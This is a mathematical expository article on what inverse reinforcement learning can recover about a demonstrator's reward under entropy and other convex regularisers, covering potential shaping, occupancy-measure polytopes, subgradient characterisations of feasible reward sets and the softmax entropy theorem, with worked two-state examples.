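# What inverse reinforcement learning can recover under entropy and under other convex regularisers

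## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to recover, and why is the answer never unique?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The observed agent is the demonstrator, though most papers call it the expert.

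Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inverse reinforcement learning to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal control policies reveal the coefficients of a quadratic cost function, and to economists of the 1970s who tried to infer utility functions from people's choices. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998. Two years later Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, offered three algorithms and described the central difficulty, which is that the same observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions. They called this degeneracy.

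Even an observer with enough data to know the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly would still face many candidate rewards. How many depends largely on what the observer assumes about the demonstrator. Much current work assumes that the demonstrator maximised reward minus a penalty on its own policy, and the shape of that penalty affects how much of the reward can be recovered from the behaviour.

### Markov decision processes and the inverse problem

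The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It has n states and k actions, and a transition law P, where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. An initial distribution ν₀ governs the starting state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward that arrives one step later count γ times as much. The last ingredient is the reward r(s,a). A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions, written π(a|s), and the agent's aim is to maximise the expected discounted total

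E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ].

The forward problem is to find the best π given all of this, and the inverse problem is to recover r given π and everything else.

In practice, an observer has a record of states and actions, not the policy. Cao and colleagues separate estimating the policy from recovering the reward. If every state keeps recurring in a long record, the observer can estimate the action probabilities in each state by counting, and getting from the policy to the reward is then a purely mathematical step. The observer can also estimate the transition law by counting, but only for actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes. For any other action, the observer needs another source of information about where it would have led.

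Some authors let the reward depend on the next state as well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this adds another ambiguity. Raising the reward for one successor state and lowering it for another changes no policy if the average stays the same. Averaging over successors, so that the reward depends only on state and action, removes this ambiguity.

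One reason to recover the reward rather than copy the policy is that a policy that works well in one environment may not suit another. Copying, known as behavioural cloning, works as long as nothing changes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could be used to train another car in another city. Economists know the same concern as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when government policy shifts, so a model fitted to the old rules predicts badly once they change. Cao and colleagues argue that a reward that merely reproduces today's behaviour is not enough for inverse reinforcement learning, because predicting behaviour in a changed environment may require the specific reward the agent faces.

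### Constant rewards and potential shaping

The simplest ambiguity comes from a constant reward. If r(s,a) = c everywhere, the agent collects c/(1 − γ) whatever it does, so every policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is therefore a formally correct explanation of any demonstrator's behaviour, but it gives the observer no information. A reward of 1 whenever the agent picks the demonstrator's action and 0 otherwise is slightly more informative, but it only restates the policy.

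Normalising the reward does little to make the answer unique. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers only rewards with non-negative entries that sum to one. This fixes the scale, but the constant reward 1/(nk) meets the restriction and still makes every policy optimal.

The other classic ambiguity affects informative rewards as well. Take any function η of the state and replace the reward by

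r(s,a) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)],

where the expectation runs over the next state s′. This is potential shaping. It works like a loan: in each state the agent receives η(s), and one step later it owes the discounted value of whatever state it has reached. Along any trajectory the additions cancel in pairs:

[η(s₀) − γη(s₁)] + γ[η(s₁) − γη(s₂)] + γ²[η(s₂) − γη(s₃)] + … = η(s₀).

The last term in the sum, γᵗ times a value of η, goes to zero as t grows, because γᵗ shrinks to zero and η takes finitely many values. Every policy's expected total discounted reward therefore changes by the same amount, the average of η over the starting states. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, including which are optimal. Adding a constant c to the reward is the special case in which η equals c/(1 − γ) in every state.

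Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this transformation in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), with the opposite sign for the potential. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment. In the inverse problem, however, the environment is usually known, and in one fixed environment many other changes may also preserve the optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues showed that if the demonstrator maximises reward and takes all of its optimal actions with positive probability, these are exactly the changes that keep the same actions optimal, by whatever margin. An observer of a single policy therefore faces at least the ambiguity due to shaping, and often more.

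### Occupancy measures

The geometry of the problem becomes much simpler with a change of variables. The occupancy measure μ of a policy records the discounted share of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair:

μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) [ Pr(s₀=s, a₀=a) + γ Pr(s₁=s, a₁=a) + γ² Pr(s₂=s, a₂=a) + … ].

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries of μ sum to one. Expected discounted reward, multiplied by the same factor, is the sum of r(s,a)μ(s,a) over all state-action pairs, or rᵀμ in vector notation. This is linear in μ but not in the policy, since changing behaviour in one state alters how often the agent reaches all the others.

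Not every probability distribution over pairs is an occupancy measure. The time an agent spends in a state has to come from somewhere, either from starting there or from arriving there:

Σₐ μ(s,a) = (1 − γ)ν₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) μ(s′,a′),

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′,a′). *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets these flow constraints as bookkeeping that keeps probability mass consistent with the transition law. To write them compactly, let E be the matrix that turns a function of the state into a function of the pair, (Eη)(s,a) = η(s), and let P also stand for the matrix that averages over the next state, (Pη)(s,a) = E[η(s′)]. Then the constraints read

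(E − γP)ᵀμ = (1 − γ)ν₀, with μ ≥ 0,

and every vector that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy. Since they are linear equations and inequalities, the valid occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided solid. As *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, it is the convex hull of the occupancy measures of the finitely many deterministic policies and lies in a space of dimension n(k − 1).

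Dividing μ(s,a) by the total occupancy of s recovers the policy π(a|s), except in states the agent never visits, where the total is zero. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) cites a textbook theorem by Martin Puterman for a one-to-one match between policies and occupancy measures, while *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that many policies can share one occupancy measure. The two claims agree once a convention fixes the policy in unvisited states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give all actions equal probability there. The convention makes no difference to an observer, who never sees the agent act in those states.

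Shaping also takes a neat form. The shaping term is the vector u = (E − γP)η, and for any valid μ

uᵀμ = ηᵀ(E − γP)ᵀμ = (1 − γ)ηᵀν₀,

the same number for every policy. This repeats the cancellation argument in one line. It also means that uᵀ(μ − μ′) = 0 for any two valid occupancy measures, so the shaping directions stand perpendicular to the polytope, and moving the reward along them has no effect on any comparison made inside it.

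### An example with two states

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Staying always keeps the agent in its current state, and moving always takes it to the other. The agent starts in A, and the discount factor is γ = 1/2. In A, the demonstrator stays or moves with probability 1/2 each, and in B it always stays.

The chance that it is still in A after t steps is (1/2)ᵗ, so its occupancy of A is 1/2 · (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. The coin flip splits this equally between the two actions, and the remaining 1/3 is the occupancy of staying in B.

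| | (A, stay) | (A, move) | (B, stay) | (B, move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy μ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Shaping term, general η | η(A)/2 | η(A) − η(B)/2 | η(B)/2 | η(B) − η(A)/2 |
| Shaping with η(A)=1, η(B)=0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Shaping with η(A)=0, η(B)=1 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The last two rows span all the shaping directions, and their sum is the constant 1/2. They are also the coefficients of the two flow constraints:

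½ μ(A,stay) + μ(A,move) − ½ μ(B,move) = ½

−½ μ(A,move) + ½ μ(B,stay) + μ(B,move) = 0

The demonstrator's occupancy satisfies both equations. With four unknowns and two equations, the possible occupancies form a two-dimensional figure, in this case a triangle. Its corners, with entries in the order of the table, are (1, 0, 0, 0) for an agent that never leaves A, (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) for one that moves to B and stays, and (0, 2/3, 0, 1/3) for one that always moves back and forth. The demonstrator never moves out of B, so its occupancy lies on the edge between the first two corners. It is a third of the way from the second corner to the first.

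Two rewards that look very different can give the same score at every point of the triangle. The reward (0, 0, 1, 0) gives 1 for each step of staying in B and 0 for everything else. Shaping it with η(A) = 0 and η(B) = −2 produces (0, 1, 0, −2), which gives 1 for moving out of A, −2 for moving out of B, and 0 for staying in B. Under both rewards the three corners score 0, 1/2 and 0, and the demonstrator scores 1/3. An observer could not tell from any behaviour in this environment which of the two rewards the agent was pursuing.

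### Regularisers

An agent that only maximises reward would toss a coin in A only if staying and moving were worth exactly the same, which is rare. Cao and colleagues observe that an optimal agent typically uses a single action in each state, and that its choice does not vary smoothly with the reward. We can then tell from its behaviour which action was best, but not by how much. Pure reward maximisation also describes people poorly, because they often choose the second-best option, and do so more readily when little is at stake.

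Both problems have led researchers to subtract a penalty from the reward. The demonstrator is then assumed to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) − Ω(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

where the regulariser Ω is a convex function of the action probabilities in a state. Convex means that its value at a mixture of two distributions is never above the corresponding mixture of its values. Strictly convex means that it is always below, unless the two distributions coincide. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the optimal policy is unique when Ω is strongly convex, that is, when its curvature stays above some positive level.

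The penalty, averaged over the agent's time, can also be written as a function f(μ) of the occupancy measure, so the problem is to maximise rᵀμ − f(μ) over the polytope. *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) sets up a programme of this form for agents that maximise average reward, and notes that the theory extends to discounting. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) showed that any convex penalty on the policy gives a convex f, and that a strictly convex penalty gives a strictly convex f. Jeon and colleagues had earlier remarked that strict convexity might not carry over. Plain convexity carries over because mixing two occupancy measures mixes their policies state by state, with weights that reflect how often each policy visits the state, and a convex Ω at the mixed policy is at most the same weighted average of its values at the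 two policies.

The usual choice is negative Shannon entropy, Ω = −βH with β > 0, where

H(p) = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a).

Entropy is zero when one action is certain and reaches its maximum, log k, when all k actions are equally likely. The agent therefore earns a bonus for randomness, and β sets the trade-off between randomness and reward. With this bonus, a constant reward no longer makes every behaviour optimal, because the only optimum is to choose uniformly at random in every state. The scale of the reward also matters once β is fixed, because doubling the reward makes the agent choose less randomly.

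As a psychological model, the penalty represents bounded rationality, the idea that a decision-maker gets things roughly right but not exactly. This assumption is more convenient than established, and Skalse and colleagues concede that human demonstrations rarely fit it or perfect optimality perfectly. The assumption can fail even in the example above, because an entropy-regularised agent gives every action positive probability, so no finite reward would make it always stay in B. A penalty such as half the squared norm of the action probabilities, ½Σₐ p(a)², can produce that behaviour because it lets an agent give an action zero probability.

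An even smaller example, from the 2023 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, isolates this difference. It has one state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 2. The occupancy measure is then the policy itself, and shaping adds the same constant to both rewards because η(s) − γη(s) doesn't depend on the action. With the entropy penalty and β = 1, the demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88. With the squared-norm penalty, it always takes the second action.

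### What "identifiable" means

The feasible reward set contains every reward for which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal under the assumed regulariser. If that assumption is right, the set contains the true reward and all shaped versions of it, because the penalty does not involve the reward and so the cancellation argument still applies. The reward is identifiable up to shaping if any two rewards in the set differ only by shaping, and up to a constant if any two differ only by a constant.

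The second property is much stronger when there is more than one state, since the shaping directions span n dimensions and the constants only one. The two properties coincide in the one-state example but not in the example with A and B. The difference matters if, for example, the effects of the two actions in A are swapped, so that "stay" leads to B and "move" leaves the agent in A. An agent with reward (0, 0, 1, 0) would then go to B and remain there, while an agent with the shaped reward (0, 1, 0, −2) would choose "move" in A forever and collect 1 each time.

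Knowing that the reward depends only on the state can reduce the ambiguity from shaping to a constant. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this happens exactly when no non-constant η produces a shaping term that also depends only on the state. The two-state example in the table meets this condition, because equal terms for staying in A and moving out of it require η(A)/2 = η(A) − η(B)/2, and hence η(A) = η(B). Without such prior knowledge, richer data from the same environment does not reduce the ambiguity.

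Cao and colleagues explain by counting why shaping is the natural limit. A reward consists of nk numbers. A policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n numbers free, one for each value of η. The count assumes that the demonstrator reaches every state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which treats entropy regularisation with general state and action spaces, therefore also allows arbitrary changes to the reward on state-action pairs that the demonstrator reaches with probability zero. The count also assumes that each probability gives an equation. In the two-state example, the probability of moving in B is zero, which may give only an inequality, because moving was bad enough to avoid but could have been far worse without changing the policy.

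## Which rewards make a given behaviour optimal under an arbitrary convex regulariser?

Counting equations and unknowns gives the minimum ambiguity an observer should expect, but it does not describe the feasible reward set when some of the equations become inequalities. In 2023, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derived the whole set for any convex penalty by treating the demonstrator's problem as convex optimisation over occupancy measures and finding which rewards satisfy its optimality condition. Every feasible reward is the sum of a subgradient of the penalty, a shaping term and, for actions the demonstrator never takes, a deduction of any size.

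### The regularised problem as a convex programme

Write ν(s) = Σₐ μ(s,a) for the share of time an agent spends in state s. The agent's average penalty is then

f(μ) = Σₛ ν(s) Ω(π(·|s)), with π(a|s) = μ(s,a)/ν(s).

States that the agent never visits contribute nothing, and the agent maximises rᵀμ − f(μ) over the polytope of valid occupancy measures.

As a function of the policy, this objective is generally not concave. As a function of μ it is, because the reward term is linear and f is convex whenever Ω is. Mixing two occupancy measures μ and μ′ with weights α and 1 − α mixes their policies state by state, and in a state that both agents visit, convexity of Ω gives

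Ω(wπ + (1 − w)π′) ≤ wΩ(π) + (1 − w)Ω(π′),

where w = αν(s)/(αν(s) + (1 − α)ν′(s)) is the first agent's share of the combined time. In a state that only one agent visits, the two sides are equal. Weighting each state by the combined time and summing gives the convexity of f.

### The disagreement over strict convexity

If f is strictly convex, each reward has exactly one optimal occupancy measure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a strictly convex Ω always produces a strictly convex f. In *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Jeon, Su and colleagues warned against assuming this and cited proofs only for Shannon entropy and one version of Tsallis entropy. Both positions are correct, but for different sets of vectors.

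For any non-negative vector μ, multiplying all the entries of one state by the same number c keeps the proportions between its actions the same, so the policy doesn't change and the state's contribution to f is multiplied by c. f is therefore linear along this line, so it cannot be strictly convex.

The two-state example with actions "stay" and "move" illustrates this. The vectors (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 0) both describe an agent that tosses a coin in A and always stays in B. With the penalty ½Σₐ p(a)², f equals 16/48 at the first vector, 18/48 at the second and 17/48 halfway between, which is their average. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) contains a similar counterexample for entropy. Starting from equal weight on all four state-action pairs, the second derivative is zero in the direction that shifts weight from one state to the other.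 Strict convexity therefore fails even among vectors that sum to one. The proof by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour covers any two different non-negative vectors, but its strict inequality holds only if the two policies differ in some state that both agents visit.

However, (1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 0) is not a valid occupancy measure, because it gives 3/8 in the first flow constraint, which requires 1/2. The transition law fixes how much time a given policy spends in each state, so we can't rescale one state's entries and keep the same policy.

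This observation lets us repair the proof. Suppose two agents follow policies π and π′, with valid occupancy measures μ and μ′, and the policies agree in every state both agents visit. Let a third agent follow π in the states the first agent visits and π′ everywhere else. It starts out like the first agent and never leaves that agent's states, so its occupancy measure is μ. But it also acts like the second agent in every state the second agent visits, because it either follows π′ there or follows π where the two policies agree. Its occupancy measure is therefore also μ′, which means μ = μ′. So if μ and μ′ differ, their policies differ in some state both agents visit, and the inequality is strict in that state.

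So if Ω is strictly convex, f is strictly convex on the polytope of valid occupancy measures, and the optimisation problem only requires strict convexity there. Jeon and colleagues' warning still holds for arbitrary distributions over state-action pairs. For entropy, *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* reaches the same conclusion using second derivatives, which are positive in every direction inside the polytope but not in every direction on the full simplex.

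### Subgradients and normal cones

A smooth function has zero slope at an unconstrained maximum. This condition can fail in the demonstrator's problem because the penalty may have kinks and the best occupancy measure may lie on the boundary of the polytope. Convex analysis handles kinks with subgradients and the boundary with normal cones.

To picture a subgradient, imagine the graph of f as a bowl and press a flat board against it from below, so that it touches the bowl directly above the point μ. The slope of the board is a subgradient. In symbols, g is a subgradient of f at μ if

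f(μ′) ≥ f(μ) + gᵀ(μ′ − μ) for every μ′ in the domain of f.

The set of all subgradients of f at μ is the subdifferential ∂f(μ). Where f is smooth, the subdifferential contains only the gradient. At a kink it contains more than one subgradient. For example, the subdifferential of |x| at zero contains every slope from −1 to 1. If the slope of f becomes infinite at the edge of the domain, as it does for entropy, the subdifferential there is empty.

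The normal cone belongs to the polytope and has nothing to do with the penalty. It contains every vector h with

hᵀ(μ′ − μ) ≤ 0 for every valid μ′,

so that no valid point lies further in the direction h than μ does. If we think of h as a reward, the inequality states that no behaviour collects more of it than μ does. The normal cone at μ is therefore the feasible reward set of a demonstrator with no penalty at all.

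In the two-state example, the polytope is a triangle in four-dimensional space. At a point inside the triangle, the normal cone contains only the directions perpendicular to the triangle, which are the shaping directions. At a point on an edge, it also contains directions that lead out of the triangle across that edge. At a corner, where two edges meet, the outward directions fill a wedge.

### Deriving the feasible reward set

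Let μ be the demonstrator's occupancy measure. It is optimal for the reward r if no valid μ′ does better:

rᵀμ − f(μ) ≥ rᵀμ′ − f(μ′).

Rearranging the terms gives

f(μ′) ≥ f(μ) + rᵀ(μ′ − μ) for every valid μ′.

This is the subgradient inequality with r as the slope, except that it only has to hold over the polytope. Let δ be zero on the polytope and infinite outside it. Then μ is optimal for r exactly when r is a subgradient of f + δ at μ. The subgradients of δ at μ form the normal cone, since the inequality δ(μ′) ≥ δ(μ) + hᵀ(μ′ − μ) reduces to hᵀ(μ′ − μ) ≤ 0 for μ′ in the polytope and always holds for μ′ outside it.

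The next step is to separate f from δ. If r = g + h, with g in ∂f(μ) and h in the normal cone, adding the two defining inequalities shows that μ is optimal for r. The converse is easy when f is smooth. Start at μ, take a small step towards any valid μ′, and compare the change in reward with the change in penalty. Since the step cannot improve the objective,

(r − ∇f(μ))ᵀ(μ′ − μ) ≤ 0,

so r − ∇f(μ) lies in the normal cone. For penalties with kinks, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the Moreau–Rockafellar theorem, a standard result which guarantees that every subgradient of a sum splits into subgradients of its terms if the two domains overlap sufficiently. Here it is enough that some valid occupancy measure has only positive entries.

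What remains is to compute the normal cone of the polytope from its constraints. The flow equations contribute their coefficient vectors with either sign, and these span the shaping terms (E − γP)η. The constraint μ(s,a) ≥ 0 contributes only when the demonstrator's entry is exactly zero. Let e(s,a) be the vector with 1 at the pair (s,a) and 0 elsewhere. If μ(s,a) = 0, then

−e(s,a)ᵀ(μ′ − μ) = −μ′(s,a) ≤ 0,

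so −e(s,a) belongs to the normal cone, as does any non-negative multiple of it. Farkas' lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities, implies that the cone contains nothing besides sums of these vectors.

Putting the pieces together, μ is optimal for r if and only if

r(s,a) = g(s,a) + η(s) − γE[η(s′)] − w(s,a)

for some subgradient g in ∂f(μ), some function η of the state and some deductions w(s,a) ≥ 0 that are zero wherever μ(s,a) > 0. The original theorem also allows safety constraints, which cap the average of some cost, and each cap that binds adds one more direction to the set.

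The result holds for any continuous convex f, strictly convex or not, including penalties on the occupancy measure that do not come from a penalty on the policy. When f = 0, it reduces to the normal cone.

### What the three terms mean for behaviour

The subgradient g(s,a) measures how quickly the penalty rises as the agent spends more time on the pair (s,a). Apart from shaping, the reward for an action that the demonstrator uses must equal g(s,a). A higher reward would make the demonstrator use the action more, and a lower one would make it use the action less. At a kink in the regulariser, g can take a range of values, so a range of rewards makes the same behaviour optimal.

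To interpret η, it helps to look at one state at a time, as does O'Donoghue (2022), in *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value in regularized Markov decision processes*. Let V(s) be the largest regularised return available from state s, and let Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] be the return from taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. O'Donoghue's optimality condition is that Q(s,·) − ∇Ω(π(·|s)) lies in the normal cone of the set of probability distributions over actions. Since the probabilities sum to one and cannot be negative, this means

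Q(s,a) = ∇Ω(π(·|s))(a) + c(s) − w(s,a),

where c(s) is the same for all actions in the state. Averaging over the policy and subtracting the penalty must give V(s), and this determines c(s). Substituting it back produces the formula for r above, with η = V.

The unknown function η is thus the demonstrator's value function. Behaviour in a state shows how strongly the demonstrator prefers each action to the others, but not how good it is to be in that state. An observer who picks a different η assigns different values to the states and adjusts the immediate rewards so that the same behaviour remains optimal.

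The deduction w(s,a) is how far an unused action falls short of being worth using. In the two-state example, the demonstrator never moves out of B, so under a penalty that permits this behaviour, an observer can lower the reward for that move without limit and the behaviour stays optimal. If the demonstrator never reaches a state, every state-action pair there has zero occupancy, so the observer can lower all of that state's rewards.

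### A reward computed from the policy and the penalty

When Ω is differentiable, the gradient of f has a simple form:

t(s,a) = Ω(π(·|s)) + ∇Ω(π(·|s))(a) − Σ π(a′|s) ∇Ω(π(·|s))(a′),

with the sum running over all actions a′. It follows from differentiating ν(s)Ω(μ(s,·)/ν(s)) with the product rule. Spending slightly more time on (s,a) means more time in s, which costs Ω(π(·|s)), and it also tilts the policy in s towards a, which the other two terms account for. If Ω has a kink, any subgradient of Ω can replace ∇Ω, and the result is a subgradient of f.

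Jeon and colleagues had found the same expression three years earlier as a solution to the inverse problem. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin had already given a solution in 2019, but theirs required the transition law and a function Q for which the demonstrator's policy is optimal under the penalty. Jeon and colleagues chose Q = ∇Ω(π) and applied a shaping term, which removed the transition law from the solution. Anyone who knows the policy and the penalty can therefore write down one feasible reward without knowing the transition law, which is needed only to find the others.

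Suppose that in the two-state example the demonstrator tosses a coin in A, and in B it stays with probability 3/4 and moves with probability 1/4. With the penalty ½Σₐ p(a)², the formula gives:

| | (A, stay) | (A, move) | (B, stay) | (B, move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy π | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Penalty Ω in the state | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Reward t | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/16 | −1/16 |

In each state, the average of t under the policy equals the penalty, so the demonstrator's net return is zero from every starting state. Since all four probabilities are positive, the feasible rewards are exactly those that equal t plus a shaping term, and the shaping terms form a two-dimensional space.

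Under the reward t, maximising regularised return amounts to imitating the demonstrator. The Bregman divergence of Ω between two action distributions is

D(p′‖p) = Ω(p′) − Ω(p) − ∇Ω(p)ᵀ(p′ − p).

It is the height of the bowl at p′ above the board that touches it at p, so it is never negative. For negative Shannon entropy it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the most common measure of how far one distribution is from another, and for half the squared norm it is half the squared distance. Now let another agent have policy π′ and occupancy measure μ′. Averaging t over that agent's time and subtracting its penalty gives

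tᵀμ′ − f(μ′) = −Σₛ ν′(s) D(π′(·|s)‖π(·|s)).

The demonstrator's policy achieves the best possible score, which is zero. In the example, an agent that picks actions uniformly at random in every state spends a quarter of its time in B, where its divergence from the demonstrator is 1/16, so it scores −1/64.

For a general feasible reward the comparison has one more term. Shaping changes every agent's score by the same amount, but the deductions cost something only to agents that take the actions the demonstrator avoids. The other agent therefore falls short of the demonstrator by

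Σₛ ν′(s) D(π′(·|s)‖π(·|s)) + Σ w(s,a) μ′(s,a),

where the second sum runs over all pairs. O'Donoghue proved that the divergence term never exceeds the shortfall and that the two are equal if the optimal policy gives every action positive probability. In their 2024 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved the equality for steep regularisers, whose gradient grows without bound as an action's probability goes to zero.

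Jeon and colleagues proved that t and all its shaped versions are solutions, but acknowledged that they had not proved there were no others. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour settled this question with their characterisation, which implies that other solutions exist whenever the deductions or a kink in the penalty add rewards that shaping cannot produce.

### The inverse problem as a game

The feasible reward set is also the solution set of an optimisation problem:

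minimise over r the maximum over valid μ′ of rᵀ(μ′ − μ) − f(μ′).

This is a game in which one player proposes a reward and the other looks for the behaviour that beats the demonstrator by the most under that reward. Adversarial algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning alternate between these two steps. Jeon and colleagues write the same problem with the signs reversed, choosing the reward that maximises the demonstrator's return minus the best achievable return.

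If at least one reward makes the demonstrator optimal, the solutions are exactly the feasible rewards. Adding f(μ) to the objective does not change which rewards minimise it, because f(μ) does not depend on r. The inner maximum then equals the demonstrator's suboptimality under r, the amount by which the best behaviour outscores the demonstrator's. This suboptimality cannot be negative, because the second player can always choose μ′ = μ, and it is zero exactly when the demonstrator is optimal for r. The minimum is therefore zero, and the feasible rewards are the ones that attain it.

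For each fixed μ′ the objective is linear in r, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so the search for a reward is also a convex problem and the feasible rewards form a convex set. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when the first player is restricted to a class of rewards, the solutions are the feasible rewards in that class, if any exist; otherwise, the first player chooses the reward under which the demonstrator is least suboptimal. They also note that if f is strictly convex, solving the forward problem for any feasible reward returns only the demonstrator's occupancy measure.

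### Assumptions

The derivation assumes finitely many states and actions. Jeon and colleagues proved that a version of t also works for continuous actions, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour left extending the full characterisation to later work. The derivation also assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's exact policy, the transition law, the discount factor and the penalty.

Another assumption is that some valid occupancy measure has only positive entries. This holds if every state is reachable, since an agent that acts uniformly at random will then visit every state and take every action. The demonstrator need not do this, but it will if it gives every action positive probability in every state. The 2024 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour makes the stronger assumption that, under every policy, the agent spends some minimum share of its time in every state. This holds, for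 example, if the agent has a positive chance of starting in each state. The two-state example satisfies the weaker condition but not the stronger one, because an agent that starts in A and always stays there never visits B.

Finally, the demonstrator must be optimal for at least one reward. If ∂f(μ) is empty, this condition fails and the feasible reward set is empty. Under entropy, this happens for the demonstrator that always stays in B.

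## Why does entropy leave only shaping undetermined, and which other regularisers do the same?

For a general convex penalty, a feasible reward is the sum of a subgradient, a shaping term and deductions for actions the demonstrator never takes. With entropy, the subgradient is unique and an observer can compute it from the policy. The demonstrator also takes every action, so there are no deductions and shaping is the only unknown. The same is true of every regulariser whose slope becomes infinite as an action's probability goes to zero.

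### The softmax policy

As before, let Q(s,a) be the regularised return from taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. In each state, an entropy-regularised demonstrator picks the distribution p that maximises

Σₐ p(a)Q(s,a) − β Σₐ p(a) log p(a).

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. The derivative with respect to p(a) is Q(s,a) − β log p(a) − β, so Q(s,a) − β log π(a|s) must be the same number for every action. If we call this number V(s), then

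π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β ),

and since the probabilities sum to one,

V(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/β).

This is the softmax policy. Averaging Q(s,a) − β log π(a|s) over the policy gives V(s), so V(s) is the demonstrator's regularised return from state s.

An observer can run the formula backwards. For any two actions a and a′,

Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) = β log( π(a|s)/π(a′|s) ),

so the log-odds reveal how much better one action is than another, provided the observer knows β. In the earlier example with one state, rewards 0 and 2 and β = 1, the demonstrator prefers the second action by odds of e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, which gives the probabilities 0.12 and 0.88. The logarithm of these odds is the original gap of 2. Only the constant that shaping can add remains unknown.

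### The entropy theorem

Substituting Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] into the softmax formula and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The general formula for t(s,a), the reward computed from the policy and the penalty, gives the same result. With Ω = −βH, the gradient of Ω is β(log π(a|s) + 1). Subtracting the gradient's average and adding the penalty leaves t(s,a) = β log π(a|s).

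Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that nothing restricts the value function. For any policy that gives every action positive probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal and v the demonstrator's value function. That reward is the one above with v in place of V. The feasible reward set therefore consists of β log π plus any shaping term.

There can be at most one such reward because the equation determines it. It remains to check that v really is the optimal value under this reward. Let V be the optimal value and let g = (V − v)/β. Inserting the reward into the formula for V(s) gives

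exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′)]).

At the state where g is smallest, the right-hand side is at least exp(γ min g), because no average of g can be below its minimum. Hence min g ≥ γ min g, and since γ is less than one, min g cannot be negative. The same argument at the state where g is largest shows that max g cannot be positive. So g is zero everywhere, and V = v.

In the two-state example, suppose again that the demonstrator tosses a coin in A and stays in B with probability 3/4, but now with the entropy penalty and β = 1. Two of the feasible rewards are:

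| | (A, stay) | (A, move) | (B, stay) | (B, move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy π | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Reward with v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.29 | −1.39 |
| Reward with v(A) = 0, v(B) = 2 | −0.69 | −1.69 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Under the first reward, both states have value 0 to the demonstrator, and staying in A and moving to B give the same reward. Under the second, B has value 2. Moving there gives 1 less reward than staying in A, but the discounted value of arriving in B is 1, so the demonstrator still chooses each action with probability 1/2.

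Cao and colleagues apply this result to the popular maximum-entropy methods, which assume that the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward. They argue that this amounts to making the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. The demonstrator would then be myopic, with the same value in every state. These methods can still reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, because every value function is consistent with it, but the reward they recover is not evidence that the demonstrator ignored the future.

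### Why every action stays in use

The theorem needs a policy that gives every action positive probability, and entropy guarantees one. Suppose the demonstrator never takes some action and considers taking it with a small probability ε. Its expected return falls by at most Cε, where C is a constant. The entropy bonus rises by at least βε log(1/ε), which is larger than Cε once ε is small enough. With β = 1 and an action that is worse by 100, any positive probability below e⁻¹⁰⁰ raises the entropy bonus by more than it lowers the return. The demonstrator therefore takes even terrible actions, though perhaps too rarely for anyone to observe.

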